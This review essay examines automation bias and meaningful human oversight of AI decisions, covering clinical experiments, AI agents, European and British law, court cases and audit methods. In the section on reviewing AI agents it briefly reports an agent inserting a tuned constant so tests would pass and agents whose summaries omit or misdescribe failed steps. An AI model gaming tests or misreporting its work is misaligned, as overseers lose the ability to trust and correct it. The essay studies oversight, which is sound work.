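A 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues showed how strongly wrong advice can affect experienced professionals. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

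Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the AI rating was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but even the experts misjudged more than half of the mammograms that the AI rated wrongly. The size of the effect may be different in hospitals, because the researchers invented the AI ratings and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that failed so often.

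Language models give doctors an explanation as well as an answer, and the explanation could make mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

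Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who did not, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. NEJM Clinician notes that consulting ChatGPT was voluntary and that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

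The trial had no group that worked without AI. The physicians who did better received correct advice on all six cases, so some of the gap may reflect help from that advice rather than harm from the errors the others saw. The result shows that the quality of the advice affected the physicians' diagnoses, but not how many of the wrong diagnoses they would have got right without AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having physicians answer before they saw any advice. The 46 participants, almost all of them dermatologists with experience after their training, each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. They then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8%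 to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

When a physician had the right answer and the AI system had the wrong one, physicians kept their answer more often if they thought that none of the sources supported the system. They did so in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one source supported it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so other features of these questions may explain part of the difference, and the numbers are small.

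These physicians misread the evidence, whereas the students looked at it without taking it in, though the difference matters little to the patient. The physicians had formed their own assessment, read the evidence and changed their minds for a reason. Under the judgment-based criterion, they deserve credit for shaping the answer, even though their judgment was bad.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect in an experiment where pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in an image were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above or below 25%. In 29 others, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice was higher.

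Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. A reviewer who rejects most of a machine's recommendations may look independent but still harm patients.

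*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases. Results from real clinics may be less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

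This is encouraging, because a doctor who examines a patient has information that did not come from the machine. But similar notes do not show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment. To show that, the researchers would have needed to compare cases where the chatbot was right with cases where it was wrong.

### Making people think first

If people follow machines partly to save effort, making them do more of the thinking should reduce their errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by comparing ordinary AI explanations with "cognitive forcing" designs, which make it harder to accept the AI's advice quickly. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

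Cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with explanations alone, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more, so these designs may be least useful to the reviewers who most need help.

This is good evidence that effort can improve oversight. The evidence is weaker for the usual alternative, adding an explanation to the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

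The type of effort seems to matter, though. In her experiment with pairs, Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every instruction for half the participants, and told some of them in training that they must check every instruction. Neither measure had a significant effect. Both asked people to check more without requiring them to reach a conclusion first. A benefits officer could tick a box marked "I have verified this decision" with as little thought as clicking "approve".

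An officer who has to write down an answer before seeing the draft cannot simply agree with it. The written answer also gives the agency some evidence of an independent assessment. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) supports this order when people are in a hurry. Time pressure made decisions worse, and the automated aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even then, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

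Other results are less clear. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI advice as both a first and a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so advice can help even if the doctor sees it first. Judging first also does not ensure that people will defend their view. The participants in the study by Chanda and colleagues and in *Stuck on Suggestions* had all given their own answers first, but some still gave up correct ones.

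If an officer must decide every claim before seeing the AI system's draft, the agency saves only the time needed to write the letter. The extra work may be worthwhile for a decision that could leave someone without an income, but probably not for correcting a postcode. An agency could save more time by requiring an independent answer only for refusals, or for a random sample of claims.

### Practice with machine failures

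Training works better when it prepares people for particular mistakes. One group in Skitka's experiment learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had the usual training and 3.31 for those told only that they must check. The training did not reduce omission errors, where there is no instruction to question or to alert people that something needs their attention.

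Experiencing a failure may be more effective than hearing about one. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment with 88 students, half encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail before (20.4%). Among those who did the longer sessions, the students who had experienced the early failure went on to open 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

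The session lasted a few hours at most, so it is unclear whether one failure would keep a reviewer careful for months. Still, the result suggests a problem with highly reliable AI systems, because reviewers who see fewer mistakes get less practice in recognising them and may be surprised by the next one. Employers could compensate by including known errors in training (a later section discusses their use in audits). The EU's AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, and a warning in a manual may not be enough to achieve this.

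Most of the students who had never seen the aid fail still caught its mistake, although nearly all had neglected some checks. From this, Manzey and colleagues infer that some people are more prone to automation bias than others. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a reviewer is careful because their colleagues are, or because they all took the same course.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

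Most of these experiments gave people a single piece of advice that they could compare with other information. AI agents, however, carry out long tasks in many steps, often with little human involvement. An agent might collect a claimant's records, calculate their income, check the rules and draft the decision before an officer sees anything.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make human oversight harder and gradually weaken the skills it requires. An agent can produce plans, actions and reports faster than a person can read them. It may also ask for approval so often that the user stops paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". The user usually wants the task finished too, which gives them a reason not to find the problems they have to look for.

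Reviewers take shortcuts when they check AI work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The physicist in Nguyen's project could not have caught the tuned number 0.27 by relying on the tests, because the agent had inserted it to make them pass.

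A reviewer may also have no information independent of the AI. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right and that the aid could not alter. Someone who reviews an agent's work may see only the agent's summary, which can omit or misdescribe a failed step. Reading the summary more carefully will not reveal what was in a document the agent never opened. To catch such errors, the reviewer has to check the original records.

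Mitchell and colleagues connect these problems to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in 1983, called the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its human supervisor gets, yet the supervisor still has to take over in the most difficult cases. Manzey and colleagues found limited evidence of this. One group of students had an aid that both diagnosed faults and carried out the repairs. When the researchers took it away, these students were slightly worse at controlling the system by hand than at the start, while students with less automated aids had improved. No group became worse at diagnosing faults.

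The evidence on whether more automation leads people to accept more errors is mixed. The students whose aid also carried out the repairs skipped more of the hardest checks. But five of these 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of 14 and seven of 14 in the two groups with less automated aids, and the difference was not significant. Manzey and colleagues also cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the problem.

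Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the systems may learn to produce more of it, and the next reviewers will find errors even harder to notice. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not measured it. Their position paper combines older research on automation with recent studies and developers' own reports, so it is better evidence of why agents could weaken oversight than of how much they have already weakened it.

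Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They add that agents' abilities may be growing too quickly for people to adjust. They consider better explanations and logs necessary but not sufficient, because a log does not help a reviewer who is too tired to read it or no longer knows the work well enough to understand it.

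Their proposed remedies include fewer but more important approval requests, regular breaks, and practice at doing the work without AI. They also suggest asking reviewers at important moments what evidence would change their minds, and tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse it to judge staff performance. Reviewers could also learn to get around it by leaving a file open longer without reading it.

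Their list also includes recording one's own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, but this is harder with an agent than with a single diagnosis. If a task would take a skilled person a whole day, an employer will not ask the reviewer to do it first. The reviewer could instead commit to the few judgments that determine the outcome. Before opening the agent's draft, a benefits officer could write down which month's income counts, which medical evidence the rules require and what would justify a refusal. That might take ten minutes, and a draft that used the wrong month would then contradict the officer's notes.

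## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement in a decision

An agency that uses AI to draft decisions also has a legal interest in how its officers review them. Many rules protect people only against decisions that a machine makes alone. If an officer's approval counts as human involvement, the person affected loses the rights those rules provide.

In Britain, someone who receives a significant decision based solely on automated processing of personal data has the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. An organisation could therefore avoid them by paying someone to click "approve", unless regulators and courts examine what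 that person does.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that other laws often still require human review and transparency for decisions outside these provisions.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

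Article 22 does not explain how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated. On a literal reading, a signature might be enough. European regulators rejected that reading in their guidelines, which state that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly wrote in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation and must weigh it up and interpret it.

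In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed another possible loophole in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts and sells them to lenders. A bank refused a loan to a person with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

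The ruling concerns how much the lender relied on the score, not how hard anyone worked. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. That would still have been true if a loan officer had spent an hour on each form but always followed the score. But the Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and many AI tools produce rankings or drafts instead of scores. *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, treats it as an open question which of these outputs legally count as decisions.

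### The British test

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are part of the UK version of the GDPR, still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

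The Act put the word "meaningful" into the statute but also relaxed the rules. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. If a benefits decision depends on a claimant's medical letter, an agency can fully automate it only if the claimant explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either authorised by law or necessary for a contract. In such a case, the quality of the officer's review may determine whether the decision was lawful, as well as whether the claimant can challenge it.

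The ICO's detailed interpretation is still a draft. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) for consultation on 31 March, and in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, it still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The basic test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is clear, though. A person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026) also lists training and weighing the relevant data among the draft's elements. Because the influence must come before the decision takes effect, an appeal officer who corrects a refusal a month later does not turn the original refusal into a human decision.

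Many organisations may be failing this test without realising it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO gathered evidence from 30 employers and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

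British officials who meet the test still have duties under older public law. Huq discusses one, the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case about school reform. It requires a public decision-maker to take reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer the question before them. For example, a benefits officer may have to open the medical letter even if the AI system's summary seems complete. The duty requires only as much effort as a sound judgment needs.

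### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches human involvement from the other direction. It does not exempt a high-risk system because a person takes part. Instead, Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* sets out, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
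- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

These measures must be proportionate to the risk. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

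None of this is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a system in early 2027 could therefore use it for about three and a half years before having to comply.

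The table sorts the elements of each test by criterion.

| Test | Elements of effort | Elements of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, with regulators' guidance | Actively checking recommendations instead of applying them routinely | Competence and authority to depart from the recommendation; weighing it against all the relevant data |
| *SCHUFA* | None | Whether the lender's decision depends strongly on the score |
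| Article 22A of the UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft guidance | Taking an active part before the decision applies | Real influence; authority, discretion and competence to alter the result; weighing the relevant data |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Monitoring the system; staying alert to automation bias | Understanding its limits; interpreting its output; being able to override it |

None of the three articles sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Most of the elements concern judgment, but competence and authority describe a reviewer's position rather than what the reviewer did, so a reviewer can have both and still sign a refusal without reading it. Only the requirement to weigh the data concerns the reviewer's own assessment of a particular case, and outsiders can rarely observe whether the reviewer made one.

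### The Uber drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as real human involvement, in one of three rulings it gave on the same day about Uber and its competitor Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers said a machine had dismissed them. Uber replied that specialists at its Kraków office had investigated the signals, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account.

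A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal judges did not. They found that human involvement in the decisions was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". The drivers had no chance to give their side, and Uber had not made clear how much its employees' work affected the outcome. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them to the drivers.

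On paper, Uber's procedure required two trained people to agree, and an effort-based test would probably have given the company credit for that. The judges expected Uber to supply evidence of something close to counterfactual influence. That seems fair, because a driver in London had no way to find out what someone in Kraków had read, and only Uber could know how often its specialists had rejected the software's flags.

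Uber now faces a much larger case about decisions that allegedly involved no human. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch regulator imposed the fine in 2026 after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has since stopped the practices and appealed.

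Uber disputes part of the finding. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human reviewed any permanent deactivation on those grounds, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. If Uber is right, the case is partly about whether a short automatic suspension is serious enough for Article 22. A later human review does not fully settle that question, because a driver loses income while waiting for it.

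### The Cigna doctors

The best-known dispute over review time comes from the United States, which has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the codes for each test or procedure and the patient's diagnosis were on Cigna's list of accepted combinations. If they were not, it passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. Doctors could sign these denials in batches without opening a patient's file.

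Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters it took ten seconds to reject 50 claims. Many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds, so the signatures served a legal purpose.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI, that it sped up payment for routine tests, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. But even when the review comes after treatment, a patient may still have to pay for a test that the insurer should have covered.

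A better defence would be that doctors exercised their judgment in advance, when they decided which tests suit which diagnoses. If a test is never useful for a condition, a doctor does not need to reconsider it 300,000 times. But this defence holds only if the two codes contain everything relevant. A patient's history may justify an unusual test, and a doctor who never opens the file cannot know that history.

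In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. Cigna had refused to pay for an ultrasound that the doctor of one plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, ordered because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. The plaintiffs argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that Cigna had let software decide instead. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed, including the claim that Cigna had misread the plans by treating the software's result as a medical director's decision. In that ruling, the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

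The 1.2-second figure is strong evidence that the doctors were not meaningfully involved, because nobody can read a medical file in that time. A longer review would have made judgment possible, but would not have proved that the doctors exercised it. California law has addressed this since January 2025 by requiring a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity, taking the patient's own history into account.

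### Gates and switches

The Cigna doctors had to sign before a denial could go out, so in one sense they were indispensable. Baum and Laux argue that being indispensable to a process is different from overseeing it. They call a person's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without that person, and corrective if the process runs by itself but the person can change or stop it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

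Suppose a benefits system drafts a refusal letter. The letter might go out only if an officer approves it, or it might go out after 48 hours unless the officer stops it. An older scale of automation placed these arrangements at neighbouring levels, treating the second as only slightly more automated. Baum and Laux consider them different in kind, because the officer's silence blocks the letter in the first case and lets it go out in the second.

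On one view, human oversight is corrective. An overseer must be prepared for the task and able to monitor the process and intervene, so as to reduce risk substantially. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require only that a human approve a decision before it takes effect, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a human be able to intervene effectively. A well-designed means of intervening may therefore protect people better than an approval step that lets every decision through.

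This explains why a mandatory approval can add no oversight. But the two laws differ less in practice than in their wording, because regulators and the Amsterdam court already expect more than the mere existence of a gate. Switches are also weaker than gates when an officer has too many cases, because unread drafts go out as refusals instead of waiting for approval.

One person can have both roles. The benefits officer who must approve each letter may also be the only person in a position to notice that the system keeps using the wrong month's income. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps run a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest having other people look for patterns across many decisions, and showing officers where their own judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

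### Critics of human oversight, and replies

Ben Green made the most influential case against these rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, as research on automation bias suggests, and that the policies make matters worse because an agency can adopt a tool with known flaws on the assurance that a human will catch its errors. Green wrote that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

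In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when such an arrangement fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, but the autopilot had suddenly handed them control in a confusing situation, and years of automated flying had left them poorly practised for it.

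A benefits officer who reviews 200 drafts a day could end up in the same position. If a wrongful refusal becomes a scandal, the agency can point to the officer's approval. But if the agency allowed only ten seconds per file, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the caseload.

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", modeled on "greenwashing", for language that makes an AI system sound safe by mentioning a "human in the loop". They argue that the loop metaphor comes from machines with real control loops, in which a supervisor's commands return to the device, and that decision-making systems have no such loop. They also point out that laws can encourage this language. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that one did.

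Their main evidence that adding a person may not help is a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of them was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better and improve it when the person was better. As AI systems improve, a human reviewer may therefore become more likely to worsen decisions.

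Defenders of oversight can reply that this comparison is demanding. The same review found that the combinations usually did better than people alone, and an agency may not know in advance whether its officers or its software will be more accurate on unusual claims. A person can also obtain information the software never had, for example by phoning the claimant. This reply is strong only if the officer has time to call and permission to act on the answer.

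Another reply is that the critics have shown only that careless oversight fails. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, enough self-control to stay attentive and act, and suitable motives. Staying attentive mostly takes effort, while the other conditions allow the overseer's judgment to make a difference. An officer who meets all of them is much less likely to be a moral crumple zone, because the officer has real control over the outcome they are held responsible for.

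These conditions may be hard to maintain in an ordinary job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their corrections made any difference. The researchers redesigned the software to make the task more stimulating, and it did, but the tutors still doubted that their work had an impact. The lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. This was a small study of a low-stakes task, but a benefits officer who never saw any result from their objections would have at least as much reason to stop making them.

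Regulators answer more directly the charge that oversight rules create a loophole. Under their guidance, adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from the rules, so an organisation that relies on one to avoid them is breaking the law. The Amsterdam ruling shows that courts can enforce this, but the drivers had to litigate for more than two years, and most people who receive an automated refusal will never learn how little the reviewer did.

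Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, before anyone suffers harm. If the agency relied on human oversight as a safeguard, it would also have to produce evidence that people can perform that oversight. The public would be able to examine and reject the plan. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues recommend asking anyone who advertises a human in the loop what effect that person has on the decisions and what research supports the answer.

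## Which evidence shows that a reviewer's judgment matters

Green's proposal would require agencies to prove that people can perform the oversight the agencies promise, but there is no agreed way to prove this. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found no shared measures. They also found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed safeguards without testing them.

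*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether anyone has told the overseer about automation bias, or researchers can observe overseers at work and count how many wrong outputs they detect and correct. A checklist is cheap, but an agency could tick every item while its officers approve everything. Observation gives much better evidence, but it is expensive, and a result from one office may not hold in another or after a software update.

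### What an auditor can observe

Most of the evidence an agency could realistically collect falls somewhere between a checklist and a full experiment.

| Evidence | What it can show | How someone can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | That a reviewer had no time to read the file | Leave the file open while doing something else |
| Caseload | Whether reviewers had enough time on average | Count staff who do not review, or average easy cases with hard ones |
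| Written reasons | That the reviewer linked the decision to facts in the file | Paste a standard paragraph or have a chatbot write one |
| Override rate | That reviewers are able to depart from the machine's advice | Override cases at random |
| Answer recorded before the advice appears | That the reviewer had a view of their own, and whether the advice changed it | Enter the same safe answer every time |
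| Catch rate on seeded faults | How often the reviewer notices known errors | Plant obvious errors, warn the reviewers, or reject almost everything |

Caseload is harder for an individual officer to fake than review time, because an auditor can calculate it from staffing and case records. An officer with 200 drafts to review in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of 135 seconds for each if they take no breaks. But an auditor can't tell from caseload how the officer used that time.

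Written reasons are more informative when they mention something the draft left out, such as a one-off payment in the claimant's March payslip. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. If only reviewers who disagree have to give reasons, agreeing is easier. A chatbot with access to the file could still write a convincing reason, so an auditor should also ask officers to explain a few recent decisions in person.

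An answer that an officer records before seeing the advice is better evidence than a reason written afterwards. Recording it first forces the officer to think and lets an auditor see what the advice changed. If an officer writes "award", then sees a draft refusal and still awards the benefit, the officer's view probably decided the claim. The draft probably decided it if the officer switches to a refusal.

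However, a reviewer may change a decision without changing their mind about the case. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with the recommendations changing the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that was in line with the recommendation.

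A recorded override does not prove that the agency acted on it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends measures such as review times, override and escalation rates, and detection of seeded errors to detect "fictional human oversight". It also recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. An auditor of a benefits agency could do this by comparing a sample of overrides with the letters claimants received.

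### Two reviewers and 50 errors

An invented example shows how effort and override rates can mislead. A machine decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewer A spends ten minutes on each case and overrides ten at random. Reviewer B spends two minutes on each and overrides 60, of which 35 were errors. Because every case has only two possible answers, overriding a wrong decision corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. The number of errors left is therefore:

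errors left = machine errors + overrides − 2 × errors caught

On average, A's ten random overrides include only half an error, so A leaves 50 + 10 − 1 = 59 errors. B leaves 50 + 60 − 70 = 40. A made the decisions worse in about 167 hours of work, while B improved them in about 33.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. That comparison would raise suspicion about A, who overrides 1% of cases when the machine gets 5% wrong. But someone who overrode 50 cases at random would match the machine's error rate and leave 95 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

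Reviewer B shows judgment in choosing which decisions to reverse. B reversed 70% of the wrong decisions but only 2.6% of the right ones (25 of 950), whereas reviewer A reversed 1% of each. A reviewer who is equally likely to reverse right and wrong decisions is not telling them apart, however long each review takes.

### Why a short review is stronger evidence than a long one

Review time is still useful to an auditor, mainly when it is very short. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of reviewers who form a judgment spend at least two minutes on a file, as do 60% of those who don't. A review of at least two minutes then multiplies the odds that the reviewer formed a judgment by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. A shorter review multiplies those odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one eighth.

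If the auditor began with a 50% probability that the reviewer exercised judgment, a long review would raise it to 61% and a short one would lower it to 11%. People can spend a long time on a file without judging it, but almost everyone who does judge it needs some time to read it. This is why Cigna's 1.2-second reviews were such damaging evidence.

The right threshold for review time depends on the work. A referee who has just heard the parties may need much less time than an officer who knows only the file. If an agency locked the "approve" button for two minutes, review time would become less informative, because every approval would take at least that long.

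Longer checking can catch more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that each contained one wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it had only one lookup, it checked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random, so choosing where to look also helped. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a benefits officer who knows which document to open should also need fewer checks.

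### Planting errors on purpose

The auditor in the invented example would not normally know which 50 decisions were wrong. To find out, an expert would have to decide all 1,000 cases again. A random sample of 100 would contain about five errors. If the reviewer had caught three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate would run from about 23% to 88%. If the machine made one error in 1,000 cases, the sample would probably contain no errors.

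Seeded faults solve this problem because the auditor decides how many errors to plant and knows where they are. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 70%, with a 95% range of about 48% to 85% by Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples. That is enough to distinguish B from A, who would probably catch none of the 20, but not to rank B against a colleague who caught 12. With 70 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%.

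The test must also include drafts that the auditor knows are correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. Ghanem also recommends testing reviewers without the machine's help. An officer who finds most errors when working alone but misses them in the machine's drafts probably knows the rules well enough, so the agency should look for automation bias or a lack of time.

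The choice of planted faults strongly affects the result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors into scientific papers and found that almost all the AI systems it tested caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. An agency could therefore improve its score by planting only blatant errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People may have different weaknesses, but a benefits agency should test whether its officers notice a missing medical letter as well as a wrong number.

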